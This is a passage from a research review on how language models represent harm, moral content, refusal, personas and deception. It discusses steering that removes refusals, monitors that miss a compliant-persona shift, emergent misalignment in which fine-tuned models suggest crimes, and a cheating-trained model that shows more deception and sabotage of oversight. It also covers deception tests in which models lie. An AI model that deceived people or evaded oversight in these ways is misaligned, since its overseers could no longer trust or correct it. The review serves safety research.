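The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational, because nobody has run the corresponding patching test on it. While the model writes out its reasoning, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the moral content that remains after removing harm, which resembles the result for OLMo. The four models differ in size, training data and architecture, so the results can't show why one relies on harm and another on moral content more broadly.

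### How a patch can use a dormant pathway

Unlike a full patch, a patch that covers only some directions combines part of one activation with the rest of another, which is a weakness because the mixture can contain values that neither request produced.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a paper from causal abstraction research, introduced a method that uses gradient descent to find directions that have the desired effect on the output when patched. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching can produce this effect even when the model doesn't normally use the direction found. That direction can be the sum of a disconnected direction, which differs between the inputs but has no influence on the output, and a dormant direction, which could influence the output but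 stays the same for all ordinary inputs.

Their example is a small network that copies its input. For an input x, the network's three internal numbers are (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. For an input of 1 the numbers are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). A researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third number. The two runs differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input, but the second number is now 2, a value that no input produces.

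The same thing could happen with harm if a direction combined two others, one that records harm but is unused by later layers and one that controls refusal but is normally constant. The false variables in *Parasite Features* arise in a similar way, except that there the second direction also varies on ordinary inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Patching a learned direction in one feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

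### The reply, and a later account

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these effects reflect how networks spread information over many units, and that ordinary variation in activations can include directions that later layers ignore.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the small network, the third number carries the signal, but its direction also has a disconnected part. Without that part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, it gives the full 5, but so does the remainder of the misleading direction. The test therefore fails to distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network, with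 or without rescaling, though not quite for the reason they give.

They also object to the evidence from real models. The patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and in a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The criticism about training on a single pair is fair. On the 4.2% figure, Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The GPT-2 result is also hard to dismiss because copying everything the block computed did not have the effect that copying one direction had.

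Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn that contrast into a general check. They prove that when researchers divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose that the activations for two requests differ by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of an activation's two numbers. A full patch raises the output by 1. A patch along the direction (0.92, 0.38) adds about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by about 1.2, because it also changes the second number, which is the same for both requests.

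Directions exceed the full patch's effect mostly when they are trained to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions exceeded the full patch in most places inside six small models, whereas differences between averages produced 0.88 times its effect overall. Untrained directions can exceed it too, since one halfway between two others produced 2.11 times the effect. Comparison with the full patch also misses some misleading directions, such as the one in the copying network, which has exactly the same effect as the full patch.

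### Which controls bear on the OLMo result

Several features of Reblitz-Richardson's experiment make this kind of error less likely. The moral and harm directions come from averages and differences of activations, without training to change refusals. R(k) compares each patch with the full patch at the same place, and no reported value exceeds 1.

The most informative control patches everything outside the three-dataset moral subspace. In the original 23 pairs, the full patch lowered the refusal projection by 0.0833, the moral subspace alone lowered it by 0.0282, and everything else lowered it by 0.0636. The moral subspace and the rest therefore have shares of 0.34 and 0.76, which add up to 1.10, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.35. If the moral patch had worked mainly by activating a dormant pathway, the remaining directions would have had to raise the projection to cancel that effect in the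 full patch, but they lowered it. The random patches lowered the projection by only 0.0005, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the effect. They provide little evidence about dormant pathways, though, because a random direction is unlikely to combine the two necessary parts in the right proportions.

None of these controls removes the disconnected part of a direction and repeats the patch, so any of the values could still include a smaller effect of this kind. This would undermine the high values for judgment more than the low ones for refusal, because a dormant pathway that imitates the full patch makes R too large. The low values could understate the role of moral content if refusal depends on it only in combination with something outside the patch, such as the topic of the request, because copying the moral directions alone would miss that dependence.

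## How harm directions form in training, and whether there is one or many

Researchers can study when a direction appeared by examining checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Steering and patching experiments on the finished model can't show this. If a direction separates harmful from harmless requests before safety training begins, it probably didn't start out as a decision to refuse. The timing also matters for teleosemantics, which ties a state's content to what training selected it for, because pretraining rewards probable text and safety training rewards answers that raters prefer.

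Few developers release their checkpoints. The research institute Ai2 does so for its OLMo models, and most of the evidence comes from these.

### Harm directions in an untrained model

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, 2026) tracks harm directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Thirty-six come from pretraining, starting with the random weights at step 0. The other three come from later training, one each after supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations), direct preference optimisation and the final stage that produces the chat model.

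At each checkpoint, they computed a direction, as a difference between averages, for each of seven kinds of harmful prompt: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. They pooled all seven to compute an eighth direction for general harm. They used about 1,000 prompts per category and always read layer 15, where the general direction worked best in the finished model.

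The directions separated new prompts from the same collections very well even at step 0. This can happen in a random network because the network still gives each token its own list of numbers. If "steal" is common in the harmful prompts and rare in the harmless ones, the average activation for harmful prompts shifts towards the numbers for "steal", and so does the activation of any new prompt containing the word.

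Pace and colleagues therefore ran harder tests, some using datasets that Wang and colleagues had built to expose this problem in probes.

| Test prompts | AUC at the earliest checkpoints |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training collections | Very high |
| The same prompts, reworded with different vocabulary | 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, near the maximum for violence and privacy |
| Harmful and harmless prompts from other collections | Still unexpectedly high at some checkpoints |
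| Harmful prompts and their cleaned versions ("bomb" becomes "bread") | Near chance at step 0 |
| Harmful prompts and cleaned versions that are also paraphrased | High again at some checkpoints |

The last row shows that sentence structure alone can help a direction separate the two sets, because the paraphrasing changed only the harmless prompts. Style may also explain some of the high scores for reworded prompts, because Pace and colleagues told the rewording model to match the training prompts' length and punctuation only when it reworded harmful prompts.

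Only the cleaned prompts gave the pattern expected of a learned distinction, with an AUC that started near chance and rose fairly steadily during training. This is good evidence that training adds something, but what it adds may not be a concept of harm. As a model learns that "bomb" and "explosive" occur in similar text, its activations for the two words become more alike, so a direction computed from prompts about one begins to respond to the other. The AUC would therefore also rise for a direction that tracked harm-related words rather than harm itself.

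Pace and colleagues also shuffled the training labels 20 times. The average AUC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but individual runs varied more at later checkpoints, and some scored high or low by accident. By then the harmful and harmless prompts form tight, separate clusters, so a slight imbalance in the shuffled labels is enough to produce a direction that points from one cluster to the other. A single shuffled run is therefore a poor control for a well-trained model.

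### Moral words and moral combinations

A better test would keep alarming words out of the prompts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, tried this with moral content in an earlier and smaller model, OLMo-2 1B, using 37 checkpoints from its first 36,000 training steps. In the simple sentence pairs, one word makes the moral difference, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In the harder pairs, the action stays the same and a milder word changes its moral status, as in lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him.

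Probes could detect the simple difference by step 1,000 and the harder one by about step 5,000. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't rely on this order, because a probe can always learn the words that distinguish the pairs it trains on. The stronger evidence is that probes trained on three types of sentence also worked on a fourth type with different words. A classifier that saw only the words reached 63% accuracy.

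This makes it unlikely that the probes had only memorised particular words. They could still have been detecting a generally pleasant or unpleasant tone, since "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all negative and probes could detect tone by step 2,000. The most informative pairs are those in which the morally worse act has the more pleasant wording. For example, giving the last loaf to a wealthy stranger is worse than giving it to a hungry one, but "wealthy" is the more pleasant word.

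Probe accuracy on the simple pairs averaged about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly moved, so it can't show later changes. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured how much random noise a probe tolerates before its accuracy falls below 60%. In one experiment, three versions of the model, each fine-tuned on different text, had nearly the same peak accuracy, 74% to 75%. But noise easily disrupted probes in 10 of the 16 layers of the version trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", compared with 6 or 7 layers in the others, which shows that models with similar probe accuracy can still encode a distinction differently.

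### What fine-tuning changes

Pace and colleagues compared each harm direction between every pair of checkpoints. The directions fell into three groups: those from early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and all stages after pretraining. The largest single change came at supervised fine-tuning, appeared in all seven categories, and mostly persisted through the later stages. Throughout training, the average activation for harmless prompts moved at the same points as the averages for harmful ones.

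Such a change may have little to do with harm. Suppose fine-tuning rotated every activation by 90 degrees. A harm direction of (1, 0) would become (0, 1), and the cosine between the old and new directions would be 0, but every request would score the same along the new direction as it had along the old one. Researchers could estimate how much of the change comes from a general rotation by fitting a rotation on unrelated text and checking whether it carries the old harm direction onto the new one. Pace and colleagues leave this question open.

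Llorente-Saguer found similar turns in small models from other families. Between the base and chat versions, the harm direction turned by 17 to 39 degrees in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.2, and the base model's direction still worked almost as well on the chat model. In Gemma-3 it turned by 73 degrees. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the base model's direction caught only 18% of harmful prompts in the Gemma-3 chat model. A new direction caught 75%, so the chat model still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

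Reblitz-Richardson tracked the three-dataset moral subspace across 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3. The subspace's cosine similarity to its position at the end of pretraining was 0.869 at step 1,000 and rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, where it stayed. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model acquires its moral understanding in pretraining and that later training only reorients it.

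After 1,000 of roughly 1.4 million training steps, the subspace was already close to its final position. At that point in the smaller OLMo-2 model's training, probes could detect moral vocabulary but not the harder combinations. Much of what the subspace tracks may therefore be vocabulary, which is a reason for caution about the word "understanding".

The refusal direction develops differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed a precursor of it in the base model from the same kinds of request, and the precursor's cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. Random directions with matched variation scored below 0.070 in 95% of cases, so the precursor is weak but probably real. Noise in the estimates can't explain the low similarity, because separate halves of the 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts produced nearly identical directions. The similarity also stayed between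 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, so the precursor wasn't turning towards the later refusal direction.

This 0.155 isn't comparable to the 0.999 for moral content that Reblitz-Richardson contrasts it with, because the 0.999 compares checkpoints within pretraining, while the 0.155 compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The moral figure that also spans fine-tuning is 0.757. That is still much higher than 0.155, though part of the gap may come from where researchers read the activations. The chat model's refusal direction comes from the marker tokens before the answer, which mean little to a base model. Llorente-Saguer found that two ways of reading the same layer of the same chat model, with no training in between, gave directions about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.29.

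Behavioural evidence supports the view that refusal emerges late in training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the refusal direction has almost no effect in the base OLMo model, which seldom refuses. It reports a clear effect after supervised fine-tuning, and little change in the direction itself after that.

A distinction between the harmful and harmless collections therefore exists before the refusal direction does. This is evidence against treating every harm direction as a sign that the model is about to refuse. The distinction may still reflect vocabulary, phrasing or moral wrongness rather than harmfulness, since a model can learn all of these from ordinary text.

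### Steering with directions from earlier checkpoints

Pace and colleagues added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the finished chat model. Without an added direction, the model refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly produced incoherent text, and even when scaled to a suitable length, they had no reliable effect on refusals. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly and predictably, and those from after pretraining had large effects even at low strength.

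The base model may have represented harm even though directions from late pretraining have a weaker effect. If fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space, a direction from before the rotation would be partly misaligned with the later layers of the chat model, whatever it originally represented.

Steering towards harm sometimes raised refusals to nearly 100%, but steering away from it lowered them only slightly. Pace and colleagues suggest that harmfulness is only one cause of refusal. Some of the asymmetry may be arithmetic, since a refusal rate of 31% can rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. Pace and colleagues also use refusal as a proxy for harmfulness, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Without something like the reply-inversion task, the experiment can't show whether a direction changed the model's judgement of the question or only its willingness to answer.

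### Seven related categories

The seven categories in OLMo share a good deal of structure but remain distinct. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse form a fairly tight group, with discrimination and hate speech further out and privacy furthest away. Supervised fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction.

Some similarity to the general direction is guaranteed, because that direction is an average of the seven. If all seven have the same length and every pair has a cosine of c, then

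cosine with the average = √((1 + 6c) / 7)

Even seven perpendicular directions would each have a cosine of 0.38 with their average. The comparisons between pairs of categories are more informative, though both directions in each pair start from the same harmless prompts.

The grouping was already visible at step 0. An untrained network hasn't learned that reading someone's messages is a different sort of wrong from hitting them, so the early pattern must have come from the prompts. Requests about privacy presumably have their own vocabulary, such as addresses and phone numbers. The arrangement changed between step 0 and step 100,000, and after training the same pattern may reflect something the model learned about harm. But privacy's position as the outlier is weak evidence that the model represents it as a separate kind of harm.

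### Fifty-five probes and one direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) describe a more unified representation of harm in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for a narrow topic such as employment scams, weapons or racial hatred. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts on its topic from ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. The probes used the output of the attention block, where they worked slightly better than in the residual stream.

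To measure how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors occupy, they found the direction that accounts for the most of the vectors' total squared length, then the next best, and so on. In all but one layer, the first direction accounted for at least 95% of the total. They conclude that harmfulness occupies a nearly one-dimensional subspace.

The choice of harmless prompts can produce this result. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, violent requests average (5, 1), fraudulent requests (5, −1) and harmless ones (0, 0). Subtracting the harmless average gives harm directions of (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their cosine is 0.92, and the first number accounts for 50/52, or 96%, of their squared length. If four of the five units in the first number come from the style of the harmful prompts, harmless prompts written in that style average (4, 0). Subtracting this average instead gives directions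 of (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the same model, which are perpendicular, and neither number accounts for more than half of their squared length.

The words that activated the probes most strongly suggest that something like this happened. The top ten words for the weapons probe at layer 16 included "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". Nine of the ten were also among the top ten for the data theft probe at layer 19. Place names and "the" have no obvious connection with either crime. A useful control would train 55 probes for harmless topics, such as gardening or chess, against the same ten Alpaca prompts. If these probes' weights were also nearly one-dimensional, the result would have little to do with harm.

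Shah and colleagues' other results also fit poorly with the idea that harm is a single dimension. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second set of probes. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so the activations separate the prompts along other directions too. When the researchers clustered the weight vectors, the clusters matched the dataset's own groups of harms no better than chance. However, with ten prompts per topic, real differences between topics would be hard to detect.

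They also steered the model along the dominant direction, which raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests from 89% to as much as 100%. They describe this as steering away from harm, which conflicts with the OLMo result, where pushing away from harm reduced refusals. Unless they fixed the sign separately, they may have been pushing towards harm, because the calculation finds a line but doesn't determine which end of it is harmful. Another possible explanation is that the model no longer recognised some requests as harmful but still gave harmless answers, and the share of safe responses isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

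### The weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. They estimated how much each weight helps the model write harmful answers:

score = weight × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

Here the loss is for a given harmful answer, so a strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make that answer less probable. Orgad and colleagues took the weights with the most negative scores, left unchanged any that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. The zeroed weights made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B.

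The pruned models produced far less harmful content, even under attacks that normally defeat safety training, and kept most of their general abilities. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing weights chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. By contrast, Orgad and colleagues couldn't remove factual knowledge this way without also damaging other abilities.

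Orgad and colleagues state that the shared weights are necessary but not sufficient, since a model with only these weights produces nothing usable. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, claimed that the compactness of these weights also explains emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave generally. In the later version, pruning the weights for harmful answers doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, which depends on a different set of weights. So "unified" applies at most to answering harmful requests.

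The pruned weights may have something other than harm in common. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of innocent questions about financial advice, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues attribute this to the topic's closeness to requests that models learn to refuse. The model could therefore be using these weights to answer any request that safety training discourages, a category closer to "what policy forbids" than to "harmful".

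### Recognition and generation

These results don't conflict with the OLMo geometry, because the harm directions come from the model reading requests, while the pruned weights matter when it writes answers. A model could distinguish seven kinds of harm when reading and still rely on many of the same weights to write about all of them.

Orgad and colleagues tested this separation directly. The pruned models usually refused to discuss harmful requests, so the researchers wrote the start of their answers for them. Llama then recognised every harmful request, but it also called 32% of the harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. The score for its explanations of why requests were harmful fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. Recognition largely survived pruning, but "dissociated" overstates how cleanly it did.

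The two also change at different points in training. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, allowing accuracy on trivia questions to fall by at most ten points, and measured how much harmful content dropped with refusal disabled. The table compares their results with Reblitz-Richardson's measurements of the moral subspace.

| Stage completed | Moral subspace, cosine with end of pretraining | Harmful content removed by pruning |
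|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.757 | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.757 to 0.759 | 95.6% |

Preference optimisation did not move the moral subspace, and in Pace and colleagues' measurements it changed the harm directions little. Harmful writing became much easier to separate from everything else after preference optimisation, but Orgad and colleagues can't tell whether the optimisation itself or something else about that stage was responsible. Qwen's base models already showed a clear separation in a related test, but they also refused some requests, which suggests that their pretraining text included examples of safe behaviour.

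Shah and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the OLMo geometry, because both concern how a model processes requests. If 55 vectors of equal length have 95% of their squared length along one direction, a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.95, so few of them can be outliers like privacy. The studies differ in model, prompts and the part of the layer they measure, and it is not yet known which difference matters. Comparing each harm category with harmless prompts on the same topic and in the same style would remove the most obvious difference.

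Such a comparison would still describe only how the activations vary. In the OLMo experiments, patching only the direction along which the differences between moral and neutral texts varied most had almost no effect on refusal or judgement. A direction that dominates 55 probes could also have little effect on the model's later layers, and a small difference between privacy and violence could greatly affect its answers.

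## From a concept of harm to a belief, an intention or a disposition

A direction can represent harm and influence a model's answers even if the model isn't inclined to cause harm. Suppose a novelist asks a chat model for a scene in which a nurse poisons a patient. The model may represent poisoning as a topic, judge the request harmless because it is for a story, and portray a malicious nurse without any disposition to harm people. A model with that disposition might recommend a dangerous dose to a real patient who asked for help.

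A feature that responds to deceit might represent the topic of deceit, a judgement that somebody is being deceitful, a deceitful character, or the model's own inclination to deceive.

### Content and attitude

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers separates concepts, propositions and attitudes. "Kill" and "humans" are concepts, and a model in which both are active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the patient will die". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition. A nurse could believe that the patient will die, want it to happen, or merely suppose it to work out what would follow. The proposition is the same in all three cases, but the nurse would act differently in each.

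Probes and SAE features usually identify concepts. A feature labelled "violence" specifies neither a proposition nor an attitude toward one. A harmfulness direction measured at the end of a request is closer to a proposition, because it applies the concept to that request. Whether this counts as a belief depends on how the model uses the information.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, activations would encode the first kind and weights the second. A feature active while the model writes the poisoning scene is a passing state. A disposition to harm would be a lasting fact about how the model responds to many ordinary requests, so no single activation could establish it.

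### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what an internal state must do to count as belief-like. They are looking for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses when deciding what to write. They give four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs.
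- Coherence: it gives the same verdict when a sentence is reworded and the opposite verdict when the sentence is negated, and it also works on combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way an agent relies on beliefs, to produce its output.

By these standards, "the model believes the request is harmful" means that the model marks the claim "this request is harmful" as true. Zhao and colleagues described their harmfulness scores as beliefs, and the evidence for this differs across the four requirements.

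Accuracy is the easiest to show, since activations separate obviously harmful requests from harmless ones very well. But researchers can test accuracy only on claims with settled answers, and many other properties coincide with the truth on those claims. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that truth probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts were only 40% to 60% accurate once the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

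Harm probes look weakest on coherence. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues trained flagged most of the cleaned prompts as harmful, such as the one about bread, but few of the paraphrased versions. If these probes read the models' beliefs correctly, those beliefs about whether a request is harmful change with its wording, but the probes may be at fault. Researchers could also test combined requests, because a request for both a bread recipe and a bomb recipe is harmful even though a request for the bread recipe alone is not.

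The evidence on uniformity is mixed. The seven harm directions in OLMo were related but distinct, and the best threshold for a probe varied greatly between datasets. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that tracked harm differently for each subject might still have beliefs about harm in some sense, but it would have no single state for researchers to read.

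The reply-inversion task is the best evidence that the model uses its representation of harm, because adding the harmfulness direction changed both the model's verdict and its willingness to help. However, behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. Honest and deceptive systems would both do better with true beliefs, but they would act on them differently. Likewise, believing that a request is harmful would lead a well-meaning assistant to decline but might lead a malicious one to help. Counting only refusals therefore assumes that the model has good intentions.

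The word "belief" is a reasonable shorthand for some models' responses to obvious requests, but the evidence doesn't yet support it for difficult ones. A more direct test would be to train a truth direction on unrelated facts, such as the locations of cities. If a high value along the harmfulness direction reflects a belief that the request is harmful, the truth direction should classify "That request was harmful" as true whenever that value is high.

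In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and B.A. Levinstein set a stricter standard, requiring stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They think models' behaviour in games suggests such dispositions, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

### Directions for traits such as "evil"

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted directions for character traits, including sycophancy and evil, and called them persona vectors. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines evil as actively seeking to make humans suffer "out of malice and hatred". That definition is about motives, but researchers find the direction by telling a model to display the trait, so they record the model acting it out.

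Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, used this approach for eight traits in four opposing pairs, such as evil and nurturing. For each trait, they wrote eight instructions to display it and eight to display its opposite, combined these with 15 questions, and kept the cases where GPT-4o judged that the answer followed the instruction. They then subtracted the average activation for one set from the average for the other. They took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so an "evil" direction could represent only the instruction to be evil.

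As expected, steering along the antisocial directions made replies more hostile, and steering along the prosocial ones made them more emotionally attuned. The two directions in each pair had roughly opposite effects, even though Zhong and Li had extracted them separately. They conclude that the directions encode "behavioral dispositions, not surface style". But hostility and emotional attunement are largely matters of tone, and a hostility score can't distinguish a model playing a villain from a model with a villain's aims, because both would score high.

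Zhong and Li then steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona. This reduced its refusals of forbidden requests from 97% to 2%, although more than half of the steered replies broke down instead of clearly complying. The persona direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal and that the persona determines whether the model expresses it.

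The main evidence is that removing the persona direction brought refusals back to 97%, while removing a random direction did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly cancels their intervention. Removing it at an earlier layer had no effect, as expected if they had not yet added it there. The experiment shows that an imposed persona can override refusal, but not that a model's persona normally decides whether it refuses. The researchers also didn't ask the steered model whether the requests were harmful. If it still answered yes, its judgement of harm would be intact and only its disposition to act on that judgement would have changed.

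Anthropic's *assistant axis* is another direction of this kind. It measures how closely a model resembles its usual helpful, professional character. In Zhong and Li's models, the compliant persona was nearly perpendicular to this axis. A model can apparently become too compliant without moving far from its usual character, so a monitor that detects only movement away from that character could miss the change.

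### The toxic persona feature

Evidence from fine-tuned models comes closer to showing a disposition, because nobody tells these models to play a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of bad advice about one subject, such as health or car maintenance. These models gave malicious answers on other subjects too. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

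The OpenAI researchers compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features before and after fine-tuning. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 most promising features and selected the ten with the strongest effect on malicious behaviour. Adding the strongest of these, which they named "toxic persona", made the original model behave maliciously, and subtracting it suppressed such behaviour in the fine-tuned models.

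They had trained the SAE on ordinary pretraining text, so they could check what the feature normally responds to. On web pages, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious speakers. The top passages include a transcript of captured wartime airmen joking about their attacks and a news report about an award for sexist remarks. In chat logs, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that describe a rule-breaking character for the model to play. Its activation separated these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93.

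These triggers suggest that the feature represents a type of speaker, or perhaps toxic speech in general. They are not evidence that the model is malicious, since a model can process a report about sexist remarks without being inclined to make any. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues chose the word "persona" because many of the triggers involved distinct characters.

Fine-tuning made the feature more active on ordinary questions that didn't ask the model to play a villain. The fine-tuned models therefore do have a harmful disposition in the plain sense that they tend to give malicious answers under ordinary conditions. The researchers also found that adding the feature to the original model made the bad advice in the training data more probable, so strengthening the feature would help the model fit that data. Under teleosemantics, the feature may therefore have gained the new function of helping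 these models produce bad advice.

Evidence that a feature predicts or changes a model's behaviour doesn't establish that the model intends harm, because a feature that merely prompted it to play a villain would pass the same tests. Someone who intends harm chooses actions likely to cause it. The steered GPT-4o's behaviour looks more like a collection of characters than a plan. It wrote in the style of a comically evil character, and in one reply it openly wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives, which would be unlikely to help it get that control. The toxic persona feature also increased recommendations of illegal acts without increasing factual errors, while a feature for satire did increase errors.

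A better test would use a situation in which the harmful goal and the villainous style would produce different answers. Suppose a user tells the model fine-tuned on bad health advice that they will do the opposite of whatever it recommends. A model that aimed to hurt the user would recommend the right treatment, while one that had only learned to play a bad adviser would keep giving bad advice.

Some results are harder to classify. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the researchers' test for malicious answers, but the feature was more active in it, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. In that model, the feature was a sign of a real tendency that the main test had missed. The feature also became more active in a model trained on data in which only 5% of the examples were bad, and that model scored 0% on the same test. It might have had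 a similar hidden tendency or might only have represented the villain more strongly, and it would take further tests of its behaviour to find out which.

### Whether the persona exists before the bad training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as careful. Because the answer's wording was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description.

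The directions Nadaf found in four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance and were mostly distinct from directions for style. Blocking Nadaf's directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

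The model could therefore represent a reckless speaker before it had any general tendency to act like one. The results are weaker evidence of how that tendency develops, because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left it with little to generalise from. A reckless speaker may not wish anyone harm, so the directions may represent carelessness rather than malice. Nadaf studied only one model. It was already a chat model, so its earlier training as an assistant could have created the contrast between reckless and careful speakers.

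Betley and colleagues had earlier found that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment, but that the effect largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course. This suggested that models respond to the intent behind their training data. Nadaf found a small difference of this kind in the first training step, but the order was if anything reversed in the finished models' answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

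### Lying, deception and role-play

By a common definition, which goes back to the philosopher Don Fallis, a speaker lies by stating something they believe to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers therefore need evidence of what a model believes before they can call its answer a lie, and they also need evidence of what it is trying to achieve before they can call the answer strategic deception.

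Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think, and would act differently if the opponent were likely to think something else. Only the poker player deceives strategically. An experimenter could classify the dog by checking whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can test a model similarly by varying its prompt.

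Few existing examples of deception by models are clear-cut. In one test in the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. In another test, a user said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon and allowed only a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that the error was deliberate, which would defeat any attempt to deceive the user.

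A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, models almost always dropped the characters from MASK when told they could stop role-playing. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore have been an honest mistake. It would also be informative to tell a model with an active toxic persona that it can stop role-playing, because if it then drops the persona, it was probably only playing a role.

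### What deception probes detect

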